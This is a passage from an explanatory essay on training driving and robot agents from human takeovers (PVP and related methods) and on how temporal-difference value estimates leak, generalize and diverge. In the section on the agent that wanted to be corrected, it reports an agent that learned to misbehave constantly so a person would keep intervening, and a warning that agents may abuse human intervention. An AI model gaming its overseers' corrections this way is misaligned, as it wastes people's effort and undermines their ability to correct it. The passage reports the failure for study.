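The version without the agent's own driving is the most relevant to unlabeled states, because its labels can spread only along the person's recorded steps. Its success rate was less than half that of full PVP, but its trainer also took over less, so it had about a third fewer human labels. The version without balanced buffers had fewer than half as many labels as full PVP. When a live person decides how often to intervene, removing one part of the method also changes the training data.

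Five college students, all with driver's licenses and video game experience, also rated the agents from 1 to 5. PVP averaged 4.8 for following their intentions, 4.8 for performance and 4.7 for how relaxed they felt while training it. The weighted imitation method averaged 4.0, 3.7 and 4.5. With only five raters, the 0.2-point difference in the last score is weak evidence that PVP is less stressful to train.

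The evidence for TD's contribution is a large gap measured over very few runs. In MetaDrive, full PVP varied by about 4 percentage points between runs, far less than the 64-point gap, but Peng and colleagues don't report the variation for the version without TD. They also tested many saved versions of each agent and reported the best, so every result looks somewhat better than a typical one.

PVP assumes throughout that the person is attentive and drives well. For the training period, Peng and colleagues prove a limit on how often the car does something the person wouldn't want. The discounted number of such actions is at most

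(m + bp) / (1 − γ)

where m is the rate at which the person lets a bad action through, b is the rate at which the person drives badly, and p is the share of steps in which the person drives. With γ = 0.99, both error rates at 1% and p = 0.37, the limit is 1.37. The factor 1/(1 − γ) is the same one that multiplied labeling mistakes. The proof applies only while the person is supervising, so it gives no guarantee for the trained car driving alone.

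### The agent that wanted to be corrected

PVP sets values directly because a simpler scheme failed. Peng and colleagues first considered giving a reward of +1 for human actions and −1 for the agent actions they replaced. A TD update needs the state that follows an action, but the car never carried out the replaced actions, so there was no next state to learn from. Carrying them out could have meant driving into a barrier. The scheme could therefore use only the +1 reward for each step of a takeover.

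In a preliminary experiment, the agent learned to misbehave constantly so that the person would keep driving. At γ = 0.99, a takeover that never ends has a value of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, while perfect driving that needs no help has a value of 0. The bad action itself earns no reward, but it leads to a state where rewards begin, and bootstrapping passes their value back to the action. More human effort made no difference, since each additional correction rewarded the agent again for needing correction.

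Li, Peng and Zhou (2022) warned in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* that an agent trained with HACO, an earlier method, might "deliberately abuse human intervention", for example by steering off the road when near the edge. PVP reduces this incentive because it doesn't add up the +1 labels, so a 100-step takeover is worth about 1 at every step, not 100. But 1 is still the highest value any label gives.

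### Approvals travel back, warnings mostly don't

Judging from PVP's loss, the last action the agent executes before a takeover should get almost as high a value as the person's rescue, even though it may have steered the car towards the barrier. Peng and colleagues did not measure this. In the state where the person takes over, the human action has a value near +1 and the agent's action a value near −1, so the maximum over actions is about +1. The TD target for the previous step uses that maximum, so it is about γ × 1 = 0.99, and the −1 does not affect it.

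The same reasoning applies to every earlier state on the path. If we ignore the network's generalization, a state's proxy value measures how soon the car can reach a place where a person has driven. This may be why PVP works as well as it does, since people mostly drive where the car ought to be. Peng and colleagues also advised participants to drive the first one or two episodes themselves, so many of the +1 labels come from ordinary good driving rather than last-second rescues. The high value before a rescue also makes some sense if the car has learned the rescue, because a state with a good way out is better than one without. But the values include no penalty for having needed the rescue.

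A negative label can still affect the values of other states. TD3 uses the actor's current choice in place of the maximum, so the target for the previous step is close to −0.99 as long as the actor still prefers the overridden action. Once the actor learns the correction, the target changes to about +0.99. The TD loss also affects the value of the human action, which may settle somewhat below 1 as a result. A neural network may also lower the values of actions in similar states, even without TD.

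Other methods do send warnings backwards. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, gave a reward of −1 for the step just before each takeover and 0 for everything else, then ran ordinary off-policy reinforcement learning. The table compares the two methods for an agent that keeps following the recorded path to a single takeover, with γ = 0.99 and ten steps per second:

| Time before the takeover | Value under PVP | Value under RLIF |
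|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 0.99 | −1 |
| 1 second | 0.90 | −0.91 |
| 5 seconds | 0.61 | −0.61 |
| 10 seconds | 0.37 | −0.37 |

RLIF also makes a weaker assumption about the person. Luo and colleagues give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. The car should learn to avoid getting into that position rather than to brake hard, and the timing of the takeover is enough to teach it that. In their experiments, RLIF did two to three times as well on average as the best methods that imitate corrections, with a larger advantage when the corrections were poor. It does need people to intervene for the right reasons, because if nobody takes over when a car simply stops, stopping is a perfect policy by RLIF's measure.

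HACO handled warnings with a second critic, which estimated the future cost of takeovers through normal TD updates. The actor maximized the proxy value minus that estimate. Only the first step of a takeover carried a cost, which depended on how far the agent's action differed from the person's. A fixed cost of 1 worked worse, because people react late and the agent may already be correcting its mistake when they step in. In PVP's MetaDrive test, HACO completed only 13.9% of drives, but it also had a randomized policy, a single buffer and no limit on its values, so the comparison can't show whether passing warnings back to earlier steps helps.

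### Later versions

*Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (Peng, Liu and Zhou, 2025), from the same group, applied PVP to a real four-legged robot and a real wheeled delivery robot. It kept the +1 and −1 labels and the TD updates without reward, and added a term that trains the actor to copy the person's actions directly. That term helps the actor during takeovers but doesn't change the target for the steps before them, so the −1 labels still don't propagate back to those steps.

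Training from scratch took 2,000 steps and less than 15 minutes. In 20 trials of each task, the robot drove straight along a corridor every time, avoided a walking person in 90% of trials and always made the required emergency stop. A policy trained only to imitate about the same number of human steps succeeded in 25%, 45% and 60% of trials on the same tasks. Imitation was the only comparison on real robots, so these trials don't separate the contribution of TD from that of live correction. In simulated tests, with a trained program acting as the human, the new version needed fewer interventions than PVP.

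*Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) applies human corrections to predicted future states. When a person takes over, the program predicts the next few states the car would have reached had it continued, and trains the policy to prefer the human action to the agent's in each of them. The method uses no value function. With real people and 10,000 steps in MetaDrive, it reached a success rate of 76%, compared with 46% for PVP, and needed 2,900 human steps instead of 4,900. Copying the correction over four steps, or 0.4 seconds, worked best. Beyond that, the person's action was less and less likely to be right for the predicted state. The agent learns what to do if the situation gets worse, but the method still doesn't penalize the steps that led there.

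Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, assume that the steps before a takeover do deserve blame. They used 876 corrections that 120 people had made to a robot arm to train a value function that falls at every step before a takeover, whereas PVP's loss implies a rising slope. A second network used the recent history of these values to predict when the person would step in, with an average error of around a second. It predicted this better than networks using values learned only from what people did after taking over. It was about as accurate for people whose corrections were not in the training data.

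This is weaker support for the falling slope than it may seem, because a function trained to fall steadily until a takeover is already close to a countdown and should predict the time left well. It did also predict better than a version whose values rise to a peak and then drop. Wang and Fitzgerald haven't yet used the values to train a robot, so it's unknown whether such training would reduce the number of corrections a robot needs.

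## How a neural network carries a label to states nobody visited

A neural network uses the same weights to estimate the value of every state, so an update made when a robot docks also changes the estimate for a storeroom the robot has never entered. The size of that change depends on how the network processes the camera images of the two places, and the person who approved the docking has no control over it.

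### How far one update reaches

After a recorded step from state s, TD learning changes the weights by αδ∇V(s), where δ is the TD error. If the change is small, its effect on the value of another state x is the change multiplied by the gradient at x:

ΔV(x) ≈ αδ · k(x, s), where k(x, s) = ∇V(x) · ∇V(s)

The inner product k(x, s) is called the *neural tangent kernel*, after *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018) by Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler. In a table, k is 0 for any two different states, but in a network it is usually positive for states that look alike. Suppose k between the storeroom and position 5 is 0.8 times k between position 5 and itself. An update that raises the value of position 5 by 0.5 then raises the storeroom's value by 0.4.

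The kernel has an exact formula when the network is infinitely wide. *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi, 2026) proves that the kernel of such a network stays constant during training, even though the TD targets and data batches keep changing. For a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units (a common type) and inputs of equal length, k depends only on the angle between the two inputs. By the paper's formula, an update at one input changes the output at another by 84% as much as at the first if the cosine of the angle is 0.9, by 16% as much if the inputs are at right angles, and not at all if they point in opposite directions.

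Even an untrained network generalizes, based on how closely the raw inputs resemble each other. A photograph of position 5 with the lights off may resemble the original photograph less than a picture of the storeroom does. In networks of practical size, the kernel also changes during training. *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning* (2019) and *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL* (2023) use the kernel to study when values diverge.

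Broader generalization can help or hurt. In *Loss Dynamics of Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning*, Bordelon, Masset and colleagues (2023) described each position in a simulated two-dimensional world by a set of overlapping bumps and trained only the weights on the bumps. The width of the bumps affected both the speed of TD learning and the error that remained, and for any amount of training there was a best width.

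### Leakage through a wall

Penedones, Vincent and colleagues (2018), in *Temporal Difference Learning with Neural Networks*, showed what bootstrapping does when a network generalizes wrongly. In one simulation, an agent moves at random through a space that a wall divides into two rooms. Only the lower room contains a reward, and the agent can't cross the wall, so every position in the upper room has a true value of 0. They recorded 100 runs of up to 2,000 steps and trained a small network on them with each method, Monte Carlo and TD, at γ = 0.99. The network's only input was the agent's two coordinates.

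Positions on opposite sides of the wall have almost the same coordinates but very different values, and a small network fits such an abrupt change poorly. The errors stayed in a narrow band along the wall under Monte Carlo learning, but under TD learning the values were too high throughout the upper room. They also seemed too low in the lower room, which suggests that zeros had spread there from the upper room. Penedones and colleagues named the problem *leakage propagation*.

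The results differ because Monte Carlo and TD learning use different targets. Every recorded return in the upper room is 0, so Monte Carlo learning pulls the values there towards 0, whatever value the network gives positions beside the wall. TD learning trains each position towards the value of the next one, and some of those next positions are beside the wall. The network generalized value across the wall, which no recorded step crossed, and bootstrapping then spread that value through the room along recorded steps.

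### How fast the error fades

To calculate the effect, Penedones and colleagues reduced the upper room to a row of states numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, with state 0 beside the wall. From state 0, the agent always moves to state 1. From any other state, it moves one state further from the wall with probability p < ½ and one state closer with probability q = 1 − p. All rewards are 0, so all true values are 0. The network's only error is that it always gives state 0 the value α (from here on, α is the size of this error, not the step size). Every other state has its own entry, as in a table.

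TD learning stops changing the value of state s when

v_s = γ(p·v_{s+1} + q·v_{s−1})

Substituting v_s = rˢ gives pγr² − r + qγ = 0, which has the solutions

r = (1 ± √(1 − 4pqγ²)) / (2pγ)

The smaller solution, r₁, lies between 0 and 1. The larger one is above 1, so it would make the values grow without limit away from the wall. That can't happen here, because these updates keep the values bounded if they start out bounded. Since the value of state 0 is α, the result is

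v_s = α·r₁ˢ, where r₁ = (1 − √(1 − 4pqγ²)) / (2pγ)

With p = 0.4, the share of the error that remains is:

| Steps from the wall | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 96% | 99.5% |
| 5 | 21% | 80% | 98% |
| 10 | 5% | 64% | 95% |
| 20 | 0.2% | 40% | 91% |

Raising γ so that a rare human label can affect distant states also lets mistakes affect them. In the formula, r₁ˢ is the average of γᵀ, where T is the number of steps the agent takes to first reach state 0 from state s. From ten states away, this takes 50 steps on average. The wrong value at state 0 spreads exactly as a label fixed there would.

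Penedones and colleagues also explain leakage with a result that Yann Ollivier published in 2018. If every step is as common as its reverse, as in these random walks, TD learning minimizes

γD + (1 − γ)E

where E is the average squared error and D is half the average squared change in the error from one state to the next. At γ = 0.99, D has 99 times the weight of E. An error that is equal across a whole room adds nothing to D, so TD learning accepts a broad, even error to avoid a sharp change near the wall.

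### What the error bound leaves open

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, studied values computed as a weighted sum of fixed features, learned from the policy's own data. They proved that TD learning converges in this setting and put a limit on its error. The sharper form of the limit, which Penedones and colleagues trace to a footnote, is

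error of the TD solution ≤ (smallest error the features allow) / √(1 − γ²)

This bound allows TD's error to be up to 2.3 times that of the best possible solution at γ = 0.9, and 7.1 times at γ = 0.99. In the row of states with p = 0.4, the actual ratios are about 1.5 and 2.2.

The bound is an upper limit, so it doesn't show that leakage will happen. Penedones and colleagues demonstrate this with an artificial update rule that meets every condition used in their proof but has no leakage. The error in the bound is an average over states, weighted by how often the policy visits them. A value can therefore be badly wrong in a rarely visited state, perhaps even one that a person judged, without violating the bound. The theorem also takes the rewards as given, so a mistaken label doesn't count as an error.

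### Situations that look alike

Suppose a robot puts cups on a shelf. Some come clean from a drying rack and others come from the sink with a film of soap on them. A person gives 1 for shelving a clean cup and 0 for shelving a soapy one. At the shelf the two look nearly the same on camera, and the network settles on 0.6 for clean cups and 0.4 for soapy ones. Ten steps earlier the images look nothing alike, because one shows the rack and the other shows the sink. At γ = 0.99, the values at that point are:

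| | Clean cup at the rack | Soapy cup at the sink | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo learning | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
| TD learning | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.18 |

The Monte Carlo values are right, since the network can tell the rack from the sink and the recorded returns are 0.90 for the rack and 0 for the sink. TD learning copies the error at the shelf back to the sink, where the robot could still have rinsed the cup. The error fades more slowly than in the row of states because the robot goes straight to the shelf. More replay doesn't help because the values along the way are already consistent. More labels at the shelf help only if the network can detect some sign of soap in the image. An 11-step target would solve the problem at the sink because it extends past the shelf to the person's label.

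Penedones and colleagues tried to reduce leakage by changing the network's input. In an S-shaped maze, they replaced the coordinates with a hand-made map that moved the corridors apart. TD's errors fell sharply, but making the map required knowing where the walls were. They then learned two maps from the recordings alone, one from a network that predicted how many steps apart two positions were and the other from a network that predicted the agent's average future position. Both reduced TD's error, though by less than the hand-made map did. They had to train the future-position network with Monte Carlo targets because TD targets would have caused the same leakage.

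These maps probably wouldn't help with the cups. They separate positions that lead to different movements, but the robot moves the same way at the shelf for both cups, and only the person's judgment differs.

### TD learning can also weaken generalization

Leakage makes it look as though networks trained with TD generalize too much. Other experiments found that they generalize too little.

Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020), in *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning*, updated a network on one frame from recordings of an expert program playing three Atari games, then measured how its TD loss changed on the 30 frames before and after. When they trained the network on fixed targets, such as the observed returns, the loss usually fell on nearby frames too, especially within about ten frames. With Q-learning on the same kind of recordings, this reduction was less than a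 tenth as large, and with some optimizers the loss rose slightly. In TD(λ), the gradients of nearby frames were more similar when λ was closer to 1, which makes the targets rely less on bootstrapping.

Bengio and colleagues suspect that the cause is TD errors with opposite signs. Suppose six successive states have values of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, with no rewards or discounting. Each value should rise towards the next, so an update that raises all of them together helps. If the values are 1, 2, 1, 2, 1 and 2, the TD errors are just as large, but half the values should rise and half should fall. An update that moves them all in the same direction makes half of them worse. Frequent conflicts like this may lead a network to treat neighboring states separately. In Ms. Pac-Man, networks did much worse if their updates spread widely and nearby TD errors often had opposite signs.

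The evidence that this harms performance in new situations is weaker. In another experiment, agents uncovered hidden pictures bit by bit and tried to classify them. With enough training pictures, the agents whose updates spread least had the largest gap between training and test performance, while ordinary classifiers showed the opposite pattern. When Bengio and colleagues combined all the runs, the TD agents showed no clear trend, and the number of training pictures explained most of the gap.

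Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, traced weak generalization partly to the order in which TD learning corrects errors. If every value is too low by 1 and γ = 0.99, each TD error is only 0.01, because the next state's value is also too low. If the values instead alternate between 1 too high and 1 too low from one state to the next, each TD error has a size of 1.99. With values stored in a table, TD learning therefore corrects the alternating error 199 times as fast, while Monte Carlo learning corrects both at the same rate.

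In general, an error pattern that keeps its shape when P is applied, and changes only by a factor c, shrinks in proportion to

exp(−(1 − γc)t)

where t is training time. The factor c is 1 for the uniform error and −1 for the alternating one. TD learning thus fits the jagged parts of the value function first and its overall level last. Networks usually learn in the opposite order. The corridor shows the jaggedness on a small scale. After the first TD pass, position 5 had a value of 1 and position 4 still had 0. A network that fits those numbers has to learn to separate two neighboring states whose correct values, 1 and 0.9, are almost equal.

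To see whether this happens in practice, Lyle and colleagues updated networks on one recorded step at a time and measured how the values of other states changed. They summarized the changes with a number, the *update rank*. It is 1 if every update changes all the values in the same pattern, and equals the number of states if each update changes only its own state, as in a table. In Atari games with frequent rewards, the rank rose during training to well above that of an untrained network, but without rewards it stayed low. In ProcGen, a set of games with computer-generated levels, critics trained only with TD had a higher rank than actors, at least early on.

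These results suggest that a critic may memorize more if it gets a reward model's score at every step than if it gets only an occasional success mark, but Lyle and colleagues didn't test human labels.

### How both can be true

In the row of states, every state except one had its own table entry, and the error still spread. So a network that behaves almost like a table can leak badly even if it confuses only a few states, because recorded steps carry the error to the rest. Weak generalization limits how many states a network confuses, but it doesn't stop bootstrapping from passing on the resulting error. The two findings also concern different stages of training, since Lyle and colleagues explain what TD learns early and the leakage formula describes the values it finally settles on.

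A critic can therefore value soapy cups as if they were clean and also fail to recognize a clean cup under a different lamp. None of the three papers measured both problems in the same network, so it's unclear which matters more in practice.

Lyle and colleagues address weak generalization with *distillation*, in which a new network learns to reproduce the outputs of the TD-trained one. Its targets are fixed, so it never has to fit the jagged early estimates. On Atari, the new networks changed their actions less often when the researchers added noise to the image. In ProcGen, Lyle and colleagues copied the actor's policy instead of the critic's values, which clearly improved scores on new levels in five games. Distillation doesn't remove leakage, because the new network learns the leaked values along with the correct ones.

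Despite these problems, TD learning can still be a better choice than Monte Carlo learning. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) compares the two methods for predicting success in LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks. The Monte Carlo model had noisier targets. In a successful run, it gave high scores from start to finish, while the TD model's scores followed the robot's progress more closely.

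### Joining recordings that never meet

In the corridor, TD learning joined two recordings that both contained position 3. Researchers call this *stitching* and usually credit it to bootstrapping, as *Graph-Assisted Stitching for Offline Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does for earlier offline methods. But two camera recordings almost never contain exactly the same image. In *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025) compare an ant on paper, which often crosses its own path, with a fly in a room, which hardly ever does. For the fly, bootstrapping can join two paths only if the network gives similar values to nearby points.

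In one experiment, an agent practiced carrying boxes between neighboring quarters of a grid and then had to carry them to the diagonally opposite quarter. With one box, a TD method (a deep Q-network) did this almost perfectly, while two Monte Carlo methods did far worse than in training. With four boxes, the TD method failed too, with a success rate of 0%. The agent sometimes dropped a box in the target quarter too early, which created an arrangement it had never seen in training.

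In the other task, the agent practiced with one of three boxes already in place and then had to move all three. Every arrangement in the test could also occur in training. Most of the Monte Carlo methods handled the change nearly as well as the TD methods. The exception was the Monte Carlo version of the deep Q-network, probably because it explored poorly. A much larger critic network improved both kinds of learning, and made more difference than the choice between them.

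So Monte Carlo learning's failure to join the two corridor recordings is partly a limitation of tables. A network can give positions 1 and 2 reasonable values if they resemble states from which the robot did reach the dock. In the box experiments, however, the methods could treat any arrangement the agent reached as a goal it had achieved, so every recording contained successes. Human labeling lacks this advantage. If a person has approved only a few episodes, the network has far fewer returns from which to generalize.

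### Critics with pretrained vision

Many robot critics now start from networks trained on other data. The critic in *OVOGO* (2026), for example, combines frozen vision and language models with about 7.8 million trainable weights of its own. *SegDAC* (2025) notes that frozen features are stable but may not suit the task, while features learned from scratch can easily overfit the training environment. If a frozen vision model encodes clean and soapy cups identically, the critic cannot learn to tell them apart by sight, however many human labels it is trained on.

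In *Vision Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning*, Hung, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested several kinds of pretraining on simulated robot arms. A general-purpose vision model and a network pretrained to imitate demonstrations helped little or not at all with EXPO, an off-policy method, but both helped with PPO, an on-policy method. PPO's average success on three tasks rose from 86.4% without pretraining to 90.6% with the vision model and 94.0% with the imitation network.

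A critic pretrained with TD alone on successful demonstrations can learn to largely ignore the camera. Hung and colleagues replaced either the image features or the robot's joint readings with those from another moment, and measured how far the critic's value followed the swap. On a scale where 1 means that the value follows completely, one standard critic scored 0.90 for the joint readings and 0.09 for the image. In a successful demonstration, the arm's position alone shows how far the task has progressed, so the critic could predict the value with little use of the image. Such a critic would give clean and soapy cups nearly the same value even if the soap were clearly visible.

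Hung and colleagues' remedy adds a second training objective that raises the values of demonstrated and similar actions above those of other actions. The right action depends on where the objects are, so the critic has to use the image. The critic's scores changed to 0.53 for the image and 0.35 for the joint readings. With EXPO, average success on the same three tasks rose to 97.8%, compared with 90.6% without pretraining. Labeled failures might have a similar effect if the arm moved as it did in the successes, because the joint readings could no longer predict the label. Hung and colleagues used only successful demonstrations and haven't tested this.

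## How values can grow without any human signal

The leaked error in the two-room simulation faded with distance from the wall and never exceeded the original mistake. With some combinations of network and data, bootstrapping instead enlarges an error at every update, until the estimates exceed any value consistent with the labels. This can happen even without any labels. The risk comes from combining bootstrapping, function approximation and off-policy data, which is known as the deadly triad.

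### Two states and one weight

Suppose a robot drives from a doorway to a parking spot and stays there. Nobody has judged either place, so every reward is 0 and both true values are 0. The critic has a single weight w. It gives the doorway a value of w and the parking spot a value of 2w, perhaps because its only input is twice as strong at the parking spot. Setting w = 0 would make both values correct.

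The gradient is 1 at the doorway and 2 at the parking spot, so the two recorded steps change w by these amounts:

- doorway to parking spot: α(2γw − w) × 1 = α(2γ − 1)w
- parking spot to parking spot: α(2γw − 2w) × 2 = −4α(1 − γ)w

With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1, the first step raises w by 9.8% and the second lowers it by 0.4%. If training samples both steps equally often, the average change per update is

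½α(6γ − 5)w

which is 4.7% of w. An initial w of 1 becomes about 99 after 100 updates. The update at the doorway is supposed to close the gap between the doorway's value and its target. But it raises the parking spot's value by twice as much as the doorway's, so the gap widens. The same thing happens at any γ above 5/6, and a smaller step size only slows it down.

Removing any one of the three ingredients stops the growth. The table shows the values after 100 updates, starting from 1 at the doorway and 2 at the parking spot:

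| | Doorway | Parking spot |
|---|---|---|
| All three ingredients | 99 | 198 |
| On-policy data: one step from the doorway, then 99 at the parking spot | 0.74 | 1.48 |
| No function approximation: a table entry for each state | 1.90 | 1.90 |
| No bootstrapping: observed returns as targets | 0 | 0 |

With on-policy data, the robot leaves the doorway once and then stays parked, so many small decreases in w follow each large increase. It takes 24 steps at the parking spot to cancel the increase from one step out of the doorway, so w can grow again if the recording stops too early. If an operator switches the recorder off after ten steps at the parking spot, each replay raises w by about 5%, even though the robot followed the right policy throughout.

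If the values are stored in a table, the doorway's value rises at first because its target is higher, but this doesn't raise the parking spot's value. Both values then fall slowly towards 0. Without bootstrapping, the targets are the observed returns, which are all 0, so w shrinks by a quarter at every update.

An n-step target also reduces bootstrapping without removing it. It replaces γ with γⁿ in the formula, so the growth stops once γⁿ falls below 5/6, which takes 19 steps at γ = 0.99. More generally, Lim and Lee (2025) proved in *Analysis of Off-Policy n-Step TD-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* that when the value is a weighted sum of fixed features, n-step TD learning converges on off-policy data if n is large enough.

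### What the labels contribute

The value of 198 comes entirely from the number w happened to start at and contains no human judgment. If w had started at −1, the parking spot would have ended up at −198.

Adding labels doesn't fix this. Suppose a person gives +0.01 for every step the robot stays parked and −0.49 for the drive from the doorway. The true values are 1 at the parking spot and 0.5 at the doorway, and w = 0.5 gives both exactly. But the distance between w and 0.5 still grows by 4.7% per update. After 100 updates, the critic's value for the parking spot is about −98 if w started at 0 and about 100 if w started at 1. All the labels were correct and every update used them, but whether the value became large and positive or large and negative depended on the starting weight.

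When values diverge, human labels make up a shrinking share of the estimate, and more replay shrinks that share further. The earlier failures (a wrong label, a misread label and a leaked value) all distort a human judgment, but that judgment still contributes to the estimate.

### Baird's counterexample and its successors

In 1995, Leemon Baird gave a more complete example than the two-state one. *Off-policy methods with approximation*, a set of lecture slides that reproduces the discussion in a textbook by Sutton and Barto, explains it in detail. The example has seven states and two actions. One action always leads to the seventh state, and the other leads to one of the first six at random. The data come from a policy that visits all seven states equally often, while the learner estimates the value of always choosing the action that leads to the seventh. Every reward is 0.

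The value function has eight weights for seven states, so it could represent any set of values, including the correct values, which are all zero. The weights still grow without limit at any step size, even when the program computes each update exactly from the true probabilities. The growth therefore isn't caused by too few weights or by random noise. The same method converges if it updates each state as often as the policy being valued would visit it.

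The convergence proof by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy depends on the learner sampling states as often as the policy visits them in the long run. They proved that TD learning can diverge when the sampling ignores how the states follow one another. With a nonlinear approximator, it can diverge even on on-policy data. In their example, which has three states and where every reward is zero, the possible value functions lie along a spiral, and TD(0) moves outwards along it forever. So removing off-policy data guarantees convergence only when the approximator is linear. They called the spiral "somewhat contrived" and left open whether neural networks could behave the same way.

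All these examples have the same underlying cause. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, traces it to the fact that TD learning has no fixed objective to minimize. Ordinary supervised learning reduces one fixed error, but TD updates change their own targets, so the overall error isn't guaranteed to shrink.

### What happened in Atari games

By 2018, deep Q-networks (DQN) had been playing Atari games well for years, even though they combined all three ingredients. Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018) investigated why in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*. They trained DQN variants on 57 games with 336 combinations of settings, three times each. Rewards lay between −1 and 1 and γ was 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100 in magnitude. They counted a run as *soft divergence* if any estimate exceeded that limit.

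No run produced infinite values, but soft divergence occurred in 61% of runs with plain Q-learning, where one network supplies both the estimates and the targets. It occurred in about 10% of runs with double Q-learning, which takes its targets from a separate copy of the network and also reduces the upward bias from taking a maximum.

The three ingredients mattered roughly as the theory predicts, with one exception:

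- **Bootstrapping:** with one-step targets, 94% of plain Q-learning runs went past the limit. With 10-step targets, 21% did.
- **Off-policy data:** van Hasselt and colleagues made the data more off-policy by replaying steps with large TD errors more often. This raised the rate from 52% to 77% for plain Q-learning and from 2% to 23% for double Q-learning.
- **Function approximation:** they expected larger networks to behave more like tables and diverge less. Instead, the rate for plain Q-learning rose from 53% with small networks to 67% with larger ones, although the larger networks played better.

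Many runs recovered, with estimates often rising past a million and then falling back below 100. van Hasselt and colleagues reproduced this in the two-state example by adding a second adjustable number u, making the values w(1 + u) and w(2 + u). The values first seem to diverge and then converge to 0. At γ = 0.99 and with small steps, training pushes u to almost 50. By then the two values differ by only about 2%, so an update at the doorway no longer moves its target much further than its prediction, and both values begin to shrink. A network with many weights may have many ways to recover like this.

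These figures are mainly of historical interest. The networks had two convolutional layers and one hidden layer, and the runs were too short to reach the best scores of the time. The rewards also came from the games, not from people. In offline learning, recovery is less likely because no new experience arrives to correct an inflated value.

### Self-excitation

*Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, by Yue, Lu and colleagues, works out when a neural network's Q-values diverge during training on a fixed dataset. It uses the neural tangent kernel k(x, s), which measures how far an update at one input moves the estimate at another.

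Let X be all the recorded pairs of states and actions. Let X* be the pairs that supply their targets, each made up of the next state and the action with the highest estimated value there, called the *greedy action*. The matrix G(X, X) contains the kernel between every two recorded pairs, and G(X*, X) contains the kernel between each target pair and each recorded pair. Finally, let u be the list of TD errors, written here as prediction minus target. One training step with a small learning rate η has two effects:

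- the predictions change by −ηG(X, X)u
- the targets change by −ηγG(X*, X)u

Subtracting the second from the first gives the new errors:

u ← (I + ηA)u, where A = γG(X*, X) − G(X, X)

For a single recorded step, A is γk(x*, x) − k(x, x). If A is positive, raising the prediction raises the target by more. The error grows, so the next update is larger and the error grows further. Yue and colleagues call this loop *self-excitation*.

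With many recorded steps, the test uses the eigenvalues of A. An eigenvalue is the factor by which A multiplies an error pattern that keeps its shape. Training diverges if any eigenvalue has a positive real part, because the matching pattern then grows at every step. Yue and colleagues named the largest eigenvalue the Self-Excite Eigenvalue Measure, or SEEM. In the two-state example, the matrix is

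A = [ 2γ − 1, 4γ − 2 ; 2γ − 2, 4γ − 4 ]

and its eigenvalues are 0 and 6γ − 5. The second is positive when γ is above 5/6, the same threshold as before.

The matrix A contains the discount factor and the kernel, but no rewards. If the kernel and the greedy actions stay the same, labeling more of the recorded steps leaves A unchanged, so it can't prevent divergence. Recording more steps can prevent it, because that adds rows and columns to A.

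### Predicting the collapse

In the two-state example, w grows by a constant percentage. A real network can grow faster, because larger weights also make the kernel larger, which speeds up the next update. For a network with L layers and plain gradient descent (SGD), Yue and colleagues derived that the errors grow like

1 / (1 − Cμηt)^(L/(2L−2))

where μ is the largest eigenvalue, t is the training step and C is a constant. The denominator reaches 0 after a finite number of steps, so the values become infinite at a definite moment. With two layers the exponent is 1, and the inverse of the error should fall in a straight line.

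To test this, they fitted a line to the inverse error between steps 450 and 500 of one run. The line reached 0 at step 605. They continued training, and at that step the network's outputs and weights stopped being valid numbers.

Most practical systems use Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step size for each weight separately, and with it the growth is slower. The overall size of the weights increases in proportion to t, and the values in proportion to tᴸ. In a three-layer network, doubling the training time after divergence begins should multiply the values by about eight. Yue and colleagues observed this cubic growth on D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets from simulated robots. Because there is no sudden collapse to notice, a programmer who stops training early might see only somewhat high values.

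The predictions mainly assume that, after some point in training, the kernel keeps the same proportions between inputs and the greedy actions stop changing. Both assumptions held in the D4RL experiments, but Yue and colleagues don't know why training reaches such a state. The derivation also assumes very small training steps and leaves out target networks and any rule that keeps the policy close to the data. It doesn't cover online learning, where new experience keeps changing the kernel.

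When values diverged, the greedy actions moved to the edge of the allowed range, such as full force on every joint. A standard network behaves almost linearly far from its training data, so an update at an ordinary input can change the estimate at a distant input by a larger amount. In a two-dimensional example, changing the estimate at the point (0.1, 0.2) changed the estimate at (4, 4) about 4.5 times as much. The extreme action therefore gets the highest value, and that value is used in the next target, which raises it again. In an offline dataset, the extreme action may be one that nobody took or judged.

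### Layer normalization

Since the trouble comes from the kernel being too large at distant inputs, Yue and colleagues added *layer normalization* before each nonlinear unit. This rescales the signals inside the network to a fixed average and spread for each input, so an extreme action can't produce extreme signals. With this change, the kernel was largest at the updated input and shrank with distance.

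They compared several common techniques on a simulated walking robot. Layer normalization kept both SEEM and the values low. Weight normalization, which rescales the weights instead of the signals, also helped. Dropout and weight decay, two standard ways to keep a network from memorizing its data, made little difference. Batch normalization, which rescales signals across a group of inputs, started well, but SEEM rose later and the values swung widely.

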